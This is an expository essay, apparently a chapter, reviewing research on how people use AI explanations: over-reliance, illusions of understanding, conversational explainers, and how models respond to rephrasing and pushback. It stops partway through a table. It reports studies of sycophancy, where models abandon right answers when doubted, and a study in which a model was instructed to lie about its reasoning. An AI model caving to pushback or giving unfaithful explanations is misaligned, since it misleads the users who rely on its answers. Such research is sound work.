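In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked 120 people about to use a university library's copier to let them go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

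| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked almost as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often grant small favours out of habit to anyone who offers a reason, and pay attention to the reason itself only when agreeing would take some effort.

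Popular retellings tend to leave out the large favours. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman combines both sizes of favour and finds that 37.5 per cent of people agreed when given no reason, 50 per cent when given the empty reason and 62.5 per cent when given the real one. The empty reason therefore had half the effect of the real one, and even that is uncertain, because the 12.5-point gap between no reason and an empty one has a standard error of about 11. The gap for small favours is clearer, at 33 points with a standard error of 14, but it amounts to five extra people out of 15. Gelman also objects that a small study allows many possible comparisons, some of which will look impressive by chance, though Langer and colleagues had predicted this one.

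In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes repeated part of the experiment and got a different result. People at the copier agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two of her studies also used requests from the original experiment, and neither reproduced its results. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than that people will accept any reason.

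### What people learn from an empty explanation

Letting a stranger copy five pages is also very different from relying on an AI system's explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a more relevant test, in which 189 people in the United States decided when imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the state pension. Starting later brings larger monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age depends on things such as how long the person will live and whether they are married.

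Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age to file for benefits after each one. A third saw only that age. Another third also read an empty explanation from an AI agent, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest also read what the researchers called an actionable explanation, for example that this person would live a long time and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without explanations.

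| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

On the test, people who had read actionable explanations came about half a year closer to the best age than people who had read empty ones. The effect is modest, since differences between the three groups accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's errors. The actionable group also came about a third of a year closer than people who had read no explanations. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), although the actionable group did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. People who had read empty explanations did no better than people who had read none.

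After the test, participants rated their satisfaction on seven-point scales. Those who had read empty explanations were as satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point, as those who had read actionable ones. But two of the three statements behind this score were about enjoying the agent, which people can do without learning anything from it. The two groups' ratings of how much the explanations had helped them were neither clearly different nor clearly equivalent.

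Satisfaction with the practice session also did not differ significantly between the three groups. Shymanski and colleagues had expected empty explanations to please people more than no explanation, and the popular interpretation of the photocopier study suggests the same.

The ratings had some value, since people who made smaller errors on the test tended to rate the practice session and the explanations higher. However, participants gave their ratings after seeing their errors and bonuses for every test question, so they may have judged the explanations by their own scores.

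### Trust for the wrong reasons

People may also trust a system because of features of its explanation that are unrelated to how well it works. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The same algorithm chose every robot's moves, so the moves were identical. One robot gave reasons in everyday English, and another only announced each move ("I will move right"). The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were estimates of how good each possible move was, with no indication of why one move scored higher than another.

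The viewers were 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no background in AI. The students ranked the robot that gave reasons first on every measure. They found the numbers harder to understand than the plain announcements, but they ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one with the announcements. Some thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot. The people with no AI background also found the numbers hardest to understand, but they ranked all three robots about equal in intelligence. One of them judged the robot with the numbers to be intelligent because its output was incomprehensible.

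Training in AI gave people different reasons for trusting the numbers but did not make them more cautious. The rankings are weak evidence because the robots were equally capable and the study did not allow ties, so nobody could give the correct answer. The written comments are more convincing because nobody had to attribute intelligence to the numbers, but one student credited them with "an aura of intelligence".

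Unlike those viewers, the people misled in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) understood the explanation they were given. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which facts a program should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected mainly to race and gender, and they most wanted the program to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a program that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

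They also generated three simpler sets of rules that imitated the program's predictions, and offered these as explanations of it. Each of 41 students saw either the program's real rules or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the program enough to put it into use.

| What the student saw | Share who trusted the program |
|---|---|
| The real rules, which used race and gender | 9% |
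| An imitation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An imitation with none of these four | 70% |
| An imitation with jail terms and missed court dates only, of the four | 88% |

All three imitations gave the same prediction as the program in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. They could do this without mentioning race because other facts about a person, such as their postcode, correlate with it. An explanation can therefore predict a system's decisions almost perfectly and still be unfaithful, because it names the wrong causes. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the rules showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the program anyway.

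Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too wide to be due to chance. The researchers call the students experts, though a practising judge might have been more suspicious. The students were right to look for race and gender, and their check would have worked if the explanation had been faithful.

### The feeling of understanding

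Many people think they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something. The illusion is stronger for how things work than for plain facts, such as the names of capital cities. One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of a thing feel they know how the parts work together.

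Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI system. Participants imagined lending money through a website that listed 16 loan requests, each with the system's estimate of the borrower's risk of default. Coloured cells showed how far each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the estimate from the average of 32 per cent. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by seven percentage points.

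In the larger of two studies, 107 people recruited online rated their understanding of the system from one to seven at five stages:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing the predictions alone | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the system worked | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions about its predictions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

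They answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. In the other study, a researcher supervised 40 people, who spent longer on the tasks but scored only slightly better, at 2.85. For them, writing an explanation was enough to lower the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95, much as Rozenblit and Keil would have predicted.

The explanations clearly made people feel that they understood the system, and the test scores suggest that they understood little of it. But the online participants became less confident only after seeing their poor marks, which would discourage almost anyone. Also, nobody took the test without first seeing the explanations, so people may have learned something from them, though less than they thought.

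The format probably contributed to the illusion. Each row explained the estimate for only one borrower, so participants had to work out for themselves how the system treated borrowers in general. In such a system, the effect of one fact can depend on the others. Having several dependants, for example, might lower the estimated risk for one borrower and barely change it for another. Someone who had seen a few rows could easily form a rule that failed on new cases.

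### Explanations from a language model

Language models usually add supporting details to their answers without being asked. These details justify the answer but don't necessarily reflect how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such details lead to over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

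Kim and colleagues gave 308 adults in the United States eight difficult factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from an imaginary AI system called Theta, which was right half the time, although participants did not know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct.

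| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

In the top row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. The differences between rows are more informative. An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.

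Without sources, participants rated the quality of Theta's justification at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so their ratings were no guide to which answers to accept. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

How much harm this does depends on how often the system is wrong. With Theta, which was right half the time, explanations raised the share of correct final answers by about 3 percentage points, and sources raised it by about 8. If people responded in the same way to a system that was right nine times out of ten, the gains would be about 9 points for explanations and 7 for sources. But explanations would help with the better system largely because people would agree with it more often, and someone who accepted everything it said would do better still.

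Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but did not open any. Some of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to open links. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, whereas chatbots sometimes cite sources that do not exist.

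Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves by including information that refuted the answer. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it did not. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

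People may find a bad explanation easier to spot next to a better one. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with the help of a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to lie about its reasoning for some of its suggestions. Participants trusted the responses with false explanations as much as the others when rating them one at a time, at close to four out of five on average, but placed the false explanations lower when ranking responses side by side.

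The ranking may exaggerate the difference, since it forces people to choose even when they have little preference. A chatbot normally shows one response at a time, so the ratings are probably closer to ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues also had to assume that the model's other explanations reflected its real reasoning, which they acknowledge is doubtful.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

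Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right, so over-reliance is not a fixed human weakness. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task unaided. To check an explanation of what a passage means, for example, a reader has to read the passage. It is unsurprising, then, that people just accept the answer.

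Mazes are different, because anyone can trace a proposed route in seconds, but finding one may take many wrong turns. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI system. On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce over-reliance, as in the earlier experiments. On hard mazes, people who received explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who received only the system's prediction. The reduction was larger when the explanations took less effort to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

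These experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance even when nothing forces people to think. They do not show that ordinary explanations usually reduce it, because few questions are as easy to check as a route through a maze. Outside mazes, the benefits have been moderate. Sources cut agreement with Theta's wrong answers from 78 to 68 per cent. With actionable explanations, people's pension choices were about 17 per cent closer to the best age than with empty ones.

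Checking the contradictory explanation about Brazil took very little effort, only a comparison of 213 million with 430 million, but participants had no financial reason to do even that because Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount. The example therefore doesn't necessarily count against this account. A loan officer who has to answer for bad loans has more reason to check. She can look up an applicant's debts in the file, but to check a claim that borrowers like this one usually default, she would have to spend an afternoon going through the bank's records.

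### Rating a moral justification

Moral judgements are harder to check than either of these, because there is no answer key for a verdict like the one about the careful borrower and her postcode. A researcher might instead ask people to rate the model's justification, perhaps alongside one by a professional ethicist.

If readers preferred the model's version, this would show that they found it more convincing, or perhaps just longer and better written. It would not show that the verdict was right, because readers and model might share a bias, or that the stated reasons were the ones that produced the verdict.

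A researcher could learn more by also having the model defend the opposite verdict, much as Kim and colleagues collected explanations for both right and wrong answers. If different readers rated the two justifications equally highly, the ratings would mostly reflect the model's skill at arguing. If they clearly preferred one, that would be evidence about their moral views, but they could all still be wrong. To find out whether a justification had helped readers, the researcher would need a test other than ratings, such as whether readers could now name a consideration they had overlooked or state the best argument against their own view.

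## Does the chance to ask follow-up questions help?

A follow-up question often shows what someone has misunderstood, which a rating rarely does. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Johanna Moore analysed real conversations between advisers and people seeking advice. Moore and Paris (1991) report in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* that the people seeking advice often did not understand the explanations and frequently asked further questions.

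Most expert systems of the time could not handle this. They filled in templates that a programmer had written, so a user who didn't understand an explanation could not get it worded differently.

### A program that could answer "Huh?"

Moore and her colleagues built a system that could try explaining again. One version, the Program Enhancement Advisor, suggested improvements to programs written in Lisp. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris reproduces a conversation about "setq" and "setf", two Lisp commands for storing a value.

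The user wants a program that is easier to maintain, and the system recommends replacing setq with setf. The user asks why, and the system answers that doing so makes programs easier to maintain. The user asks why again, and the system answers that setf can store a value in any "generalized variable", while setq works only with simple ones. When the user asks what a generalized variable is, the system defines it as a storage location that any "accessor function" can name. The user types "Huh?", and the system gives the two halves of a Lisp pair as examples.

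The system could answer "Huh?" because it had kept the plan behind its explanation. It made each plan as follows:

1. It set a goal, such as getting the user to know what a generalized variable is.
2. It searched a library of strategies for ones that might achieve the goal, such as a definition, some examples or an analogy, and chose one that suited the user and the conversation so far.
3. It divided the goal into smaller ones until each was simple enough to put into words.
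4. It stored the plan, along with the strategies it had not used and anything it had assumed about the user.

"Huh?" does not identify what went wrong, but the system could use its stored plan to narrow it down. The latest goal was to explain a term and the strategy was to define it, so the definition had probably failed. The system ruled out repeating it and chose examples instead. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, describe using the same record to interpret an ambiguous question. The user's second "why?" could have meant "Why do you want the program to be easier to maintain?", which is how MYCIN would have taken it. Moore's system took it to be about the last thing it had told the user, as most people would.

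Even so, typed questions were hard for a computer to interpret, especially when they mixed remarks about the explanation with remarks about its subject. In 1990, *Pointing* proposed letting users point to the part of an explanation they wanted clarified.

The system's replies came from the same stored knowledge that had produced its advice, as XPLAIN's had. Moore and Paris insisted on this because programmers keep changing a program, and explanations written in advance may no longer match it. But a sample conversation shows only what a system can do, so to find out whether follow-up questions help people, researchers have to compare users who can ask them with users who cannot.

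### What practitioners ask for

Three decades later, people who used explanation methods at work still could not question them. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 regular users of tools such as LIME. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and 12 were policy researchers who studied financial decisions such as loan approvals. Twenty-four disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask questions of their own. One called it "extremely frustrating". All but two brought up the idea of a dialogue before the interviewers did, so leading questions are unlikely to explain the result.

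Many of them imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis. However, 24 of them disliked not knowing how accurate the explanations were, and a conversation alone would not solve that problem. Only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood those of any other method, so they would have had trouble telling a good answer to a follow-up question from a bad one.

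### Talking compared with reading

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested whether a conversation helps people to use an explanation. The 120 participants, students and staff at a university in Singapore, saw five images, each with the answers of three image classifiers. The classifiers always gave the same answer, so participants had to use the explanations to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. Each explanation marked the parts of the image that had most influenced the answer, either with LIME or with a coloured heatmap. In one case, all three classifiers recognised a Siamese cat, but the best one relied on the cat's head and body, while another relied partly on the background.

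Half of the participants then discussed another example in an online chat. They believed they were talking to an AI system, but a human expert typed the replies. The other half studied written material about the example for 15 minutes, the average length of a chat. Everyone then retook the test.

| Explanation and activity | Right choices, before and after | Trust in the explanation method out of 7, before and after |
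|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38%, 53% | 4.15, 4.92 |
| LIME, reading | 37%, 40% | 4.37, 4.36 |
| Heatmap, conversation | 82%, 92% | 4.40, 5.19 |
| Heatmap, reading | 81%, 79% | 4.22, 4.42 |

With either kind of explanation, conversation improved people's choices by 12 percentage points more than reading did, or a little over half a question on a five-question test. People's ratings of their own understanding rose by about 1.3 points out of seven after a conversation, but by no more than a third of a point after reading.

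The participants asked 397 questions. Almost half were about explanation methods, either what they are (95) or how they work (91). Another 153 were about machine learning in general, such as what a deep learning model is or how accurate this one was. In 42 questions, participants asked for a different explanation or a comparison with one. Only 16 were about how to read the picture, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the pictures were easy to understand.

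But several people had misread the heatmap as a record of temperature. One asked how the system could measure an animal's heat from a photograph, and another asked whether it needed a heat sensor. The experts had not expected this misreading, and a longer written explanation might never have mentioned it. The best argument for conversation is probably that the person explaining can correct a mistake nobody anticipated.

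The experiment shows what a human expert can achieve, which a chatbot may not match. The expert could give people new information, whereas the readers had only the original material. A fairer comparison would have given the readers written answers to the most common questions. Zhang and colleagues also chose images for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, so people could do well by trusting the classifier whose explanation looked more sensible. The same habit misled the law students who approved a program because its explanation left out race and gender. The study did not examine whether people's increased trust was justified.

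Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested a much simpler dialogue in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*. In April 2024, they recruited 200 people online to learn how a program predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. One group read a report with all the explanations. The other group could get the same explanations by choosing questions from a list, such as which facts mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed. Before and after this training, everyone made predictions about the same ten people.

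The two groups began at about the same level, but the dialogue group, who had chosen questions, predicted the program's answers better afterwards (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the dialogue group would outscore one from the report group about 65 per cent of the time, if ties count as half. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the program or in how confident they were in their final predictions.

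This is better evidence for dialogue itself, because both groups had access to the same information. But the researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who had justified their final answers by a fact that the program ignored. If one group contained more of these people than the other, excluding them could have changed the result.

In the dialogue group, the people who understood the program best often asked first which facts mattered most and then what would happen if particular facts changed. People who asked more questions about particular facts tended to understand the program better (a correlation of 0.51), though this may be because keener participants both asked more and learned more. Yet both the best and the worst performers rated the what-if answers as the least useful.

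A third experiment measured only what people thought of the conversation. In *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024), 54 people played loan applicants and questioned a chatbot about the decision. Everyone could ask several questions, but only 29 people could follow up on an answer by asking for more detail, a different kind of explanation or a check by another method. Those 29 gave more positive ratings than the other 25 and spent longer on the study, about 18 minutes compared with 12 and a half.

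These ratings are weak evidence that follow-ups help. The comparison takes the difference between the two groups' counts of positive responses, but the follow-up group had four more people. That group also had every chart described in words, which several people in the other group had asked for. The follow-up group may have been pleased with the descriptions rather than with the chance to ask more.

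### When conversation makes people agree

A conversation can also make people too willing to accept advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group received only the advice. A second could also look up five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. Two more groups got these explanations from a chatbot by choosing questions from menus, and for one of these groups the chatbot also directed people back to the factors behind their own first decision. The last group typed questions freely to an agent built on the language model GPT-4, which could run the same explanation methods and describe the results.

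| What people had besides the advice | Final decisions that were right | Switched to the advice when only it was right | Kept their answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chatbot with menus | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot that raised their own factors | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 agent | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The last column measures over-reliance. People who had made the right decision alone usually switched to wrong advice if they had any kind of explanation, and did so most often if they had the GPT-4 agent. The agent's users did significantly worse on this measure than the dashboard's users, but the menu chatbots' users did not. Explanations also helped some people accept correct advice, although only the first menu chatbot's users differed significantly from those without explanations. The gains and losses roughly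 cancelled out, and the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 70 per cent of the time, more often than the average person in any group.

The paper's tests found no significant difference in understanding or trust between users of the conversational interface and users of the dashboard, although its abstract says the conversational interface improved both. Users of the GPT-4 agent were worse than the other groups given explanations at identifying the factors that most influenced the system. They also spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes compared with 34 for dashboard users.

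He and colleagues suspect that fluent conversation strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth. That would fit their results, but they did not test it directly. They also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans, and newer language models might affect people differently.

These results are compatible with those of Mindlin and colleagues, whose participants were learning to predict a program's output. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to judge whether the advice was right. Someone who learns that a lending system weighs income heavily can predict its next answer more accurately without being any better at spotting its mistakes.

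### Conclusions an explanation does not support

People can also read an explanation correctly and then infer something from it that it does not show. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI system that scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. They showed each person three explanations of one applicant's score and asked the same four questions about each explanation. No single explanation contained the answers to all four, but people rarely noticed when an answer was missing.

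One explanation listed how much each fact about Alex had raised or lowered the score. A participant reasoned that because three facts had lowered the score, their values must be too low and Alex should increase them. This doesn't follow, because a large debt can lower a score, and borrowing more might lower it further.

Another explanation used curves to show how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same. All nine people judged how much each fact had mattered to Alex's score by the steepness or shape of its curve. But a curve may be steep only at values far from Alex's own. The third explanation gave the smallest set of changes that would produce a better score, and seven people assumed that the facts in it had mattered most to the original score.

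Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they leave out technical details for simplicity, including some that readers need to understand what the explanation can show. People filled the gaps with their own assumptions.

The researchers then put all three explanations on one dashboard. Together the explanations answered every question, but people often kept to the one they found most intuitive. One participant had judged the importance of each fact from the curves, saw that the list of contributions seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Next, the participants used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. It gave them the missing information but did not correct the mistaken inference, and several participants still believed it afterwards.

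The researchers therefore built a chatbot that also corrects the inference. Suppose a user is looking at the curves and asks which fact mattered most. The system identifies this as a question about importance and checks a stored description of what the curves can show. It replies that the curves show the effect of changing one fact, not how much each fact contributed to this score. It then displays the list of contributions and explains why that list answers her question. The design draws on research showing that people give up misconceptions more readily when someone both explains the error and offers a correct alternative.

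In an online test, 316 people saw either the list of contributions or the curves. Some had only this explanation and a short note about it. Others could also question a chatbot about the explanation's limits, and the rest had the full system, which added a suitable explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

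| What people had during practice | List of contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note only | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that explained limits | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also added a suitable explanation | 66% | 61% |

People who had used the full system had not simply become more cautious. They also did about 13 percentage points better on the other four questions than people who had only the explanation and note. Someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 100 per cent on these six questions and zero on the other four.

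The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because their users had to ask at least ten questions during practice and spent five or six minutes longer on the study. No chatbot in the online test gave further explanations without also correcting users, so the evidence that more explanations are not enough comes mainly from the nine interviews. Even with the full system, people missed more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer.

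Among people who saw the same list of contributions, those whose chatbot only explained its limits rated the list as less detailed than did those who had no chatbot. A developer guided by ratings might therefore remove a warning that helps people.

### Where the replies come from

In Xuan and colleagues' system, a language model interprets each question and words the reply, but separate programs calculate the explanation by running the credit model. Moore's system built its replies from the record of how it had reached its advice. When asked about its own judgement, an ordinary chatbot usually writes more text without running such a calculation or consulting such a record.

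Suppose the loan applicant asks whether the system would have recommended lending if she had owed 3,000 dollars less. An explainer that computes its replies changes the figure, runs the system again and reports the result. A language model on its own predicts the result without testing it. The prediction may well be right, since models' explanations help people predict what the models will do. If she asks five more questions and the answers all agree, that is little reassurance, because the model writes each answer to follow on from the earlier ones.

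Lakkaraju and colleagues give an imagined example of a computed reply. A doctor is surprised by how much living in a city affects a model's predictions of lung cancer. The system changes that fact for 15 patients and reports that the prediction reverses for four of them. The doctor now knows something about the model that she could check.

Replies computed with an explanation method can still mislead. The GPT-4 agent in He and colleagues' experiment had access to real explanation methods, and its users relied on wrong advice the most. A language model can also add claims that the calculation does not support. The calculation may also be only an approximation, as LIME's is. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants raised the question of faithfulness, asking how anyone could be sure that the explanation method followed the same logic as the classifier.

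Developers could compute replies for language models too, by having a program rerun the model on altered versions of a request.

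## What happens when a user rephrases the question or doubts the answer?

People mostly ask follow-up questions to understand an answer. If they are dissatisfied with it, they may instead rephrase the request or tell the system that it is wrong. Either can change the answer, even if the user has added no new facts about the case.

### How people try again

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for attempts to rescue a failed exchange in records of real conversations. They distinguished these:

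- In a reformulation, the user makes the same request in different words.
- In a repair, the user corrects a misunderstanding, for example "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python".
- In a restart, the user leaves the conversation and opens a new one with a reworded or corrected version of the request.

The researchers used a language model to label the messages in two collections of conversations with AI assistants, WildChat and Bing Chat. On average, 5 per cent of users' messages rephrased a request and 18 per cent corrected the assistant. In a third collection, where a person played the assistant, the figures were 4 and 3 per cent. Users therefore rephrased at similar rates but corrected the AI assistants six times as often. Some of that gap may come from the tasks, which differed between the collections.

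Shaikh and colleagues think AI assistants guess what users want when they should ask. Yet the AI assistants asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their messages, as often as the human assistants did. The clearer difference was in follow-up questions, which the AI assistants hardly ever asked.

Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7 per cent of conversations restarted one from the previous half hour. Users were also more likely to try to fix a failure if they had just tried to fix one: 30 per cent of messages right after such an attempt were another attempt, compared with 12 per cent at the start. Hard tasks and demanding users would produce the same pattern, so the first failure did not necessarily cause the second.

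Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted WildChat messages differently. In 26.5 per cent of messages, the user tried a request again with some feedback, and in another 4.8 per cent the user simply repeated it. Together these make up about 31 per cent of all messages, or 43 per cent of those after the opening request. Only 1.25 per cent expressed satisfaction.

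The two sets of figures are not comparable. Jin and colleagues counted a refinement of the request as a renewed attempt, but a substantial rewording as a new request. They also found that 83 per cent of messages after the fifth turn were renewed attempts with feedback, though satisfied users had presumably left by then. The conversations were with older OpenAI models, and Jin and colleagues expect the shares to change as models improve.

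Researchers can learn little from logs about people who give up silently. In *Analyzing and Simulating User Utterance Reformulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Wang and Balog (2022) studied 150 people seeking a film, a song or a travel plan from one of five chatbots. When the chatbot failed to understand, persistent users typically rephrased the request, then simplified it, and then gave up. The researchers had told participants to keep trying, so the study doesn't show how many people would normally persist. The chatbots also predated today's language models, which nearly always produce a fluent answer. Users can easily see that "I don't understand" is a failure, but they may not be able to tell whether a second fluent answer is better than the first.

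### The same question in other words

A language model computes its answer from the exact text it receives. Suppose it gives "refuse" a probability of 52 per cent and "lend" 48 per cent for a loan application. A small change in the request might make "lend" the more likely answer. If the model had given "refuse" 99 per cent, the same change would probably make no difference. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that even changing the number of questions processed together altered a few answers that were nearly tied.

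When the answer changes, the reasons change too, because the model writes them to fit the answer. Given the same loan file, it might cite the applicant's debts after recommending refusal, and her record of paying on time after recommending the loan.

Sometimes the rewording changes the question. "Can she afford this loan?" and "Is she too risky?" may sound alike to a hurried loan officer, but the answer to both might be yes for a woman with a good income and an unstable job. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently by chance, so a researcher has to ask each version several times to isolate the effect of wording. Rewording a question within the same conversation also leaves the first answer in view and hints that it was unsatisfactory, and starting a new conversation avoids both effects.

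Tests in different languages suggest how much the form of a question can matter. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published tests of up to 33 models on climate science in 13 languages. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), average accuracy was 88.6 per cent in English, 83.6 in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4 in Urdu and 78.3 in Swahili. If the questions were the same in each language, at least one answer in ten was right in English and wrong in Swahili. Rephrasing a question in English would presumably matter less, because models learn from far more English text than Swahili. But even one word can change an answer, as when "greyish" changed a model's verdict about the man sweeping the ground.

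A user might therefore ask the same thing in several ways and see whether the answers agree. This has some value, since research cited in *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) found that taking the most common of several attempts improved models' accuracy in mathematics and common-sense reasoning. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every answer comes from the same model. For example, a model might be asked 100 questions, each in five wordings. It gets 75 right every time, gives the same wrong answer every time to 15, and wavers on the other 10, where it is right half the time. A single answer is then right 80 per cent of the time. When all five answers agree, they are right in 75 cases out of 90, or 83 per cent.

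The user learns more from disagreement in this example, because it marks the questions on which the model does no better than a coin toss. Neither agreement nor disagreement is much evidence of the model's reasons. A lending model that relied on postcodes could refuse the same applicant under every wording and give her income as the reason each time.

### When doubt improves the answers

Pushback is a user's expression of doubt or disagreement, with or without an argument. It can lead a model to abandon a right answer, a failing that researchers call sycophancy, or to correct a wrong one. Many studies count only how often models abandon right answers, but Lee measures both effects. The cave rate, k, is the share of right answers that become wrong after pushback, and the correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that become right.

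Let a be the share of answers that were right at first. Pushback then loses a × k of them and gains (1 − a) × c, so accuracy rises if

(1 − a)c > ak, which is the same as a < c/(c + k).

If a model, when doubted, corrects 40 per cent of its wrong answers and abandons 10 per cent of its right ones, the threshold is a starting accuracy of 0.4/0.5, or 80 per cent. With these rates, a model that starts at 60 per cent loses 6 points and gains 16, rising to 70. One that starts at 90 per cent loses 9 points and gains 4, falling to 85, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

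This calculation assumes that the user doubts every answer, but real users choose which answers to doubt. An experienced loan officer might challenge only the advice that looks odd to her, and perhaps half of that advice is wrong, even though the system is right 90 per cent of the time overall. With the same rates, her doubts would raise accuracy on those cases from 50 to 65 per cent. Someone with a firm misconception, however, challenges the system mainly when it is right.

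### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer they replied "Are you sure?". In a separate run, they started from the same first answer and replied "You are wrong!" instead. The cave and correction rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Cave rate, correction rate | Right after "You are wrong!" | Cave rate, correction rate |
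|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 1%, 23% | 166 | 8%, 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 54%, 9% | 114 | 23%, 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 7%, 14% | 49 | 71%, 16% |
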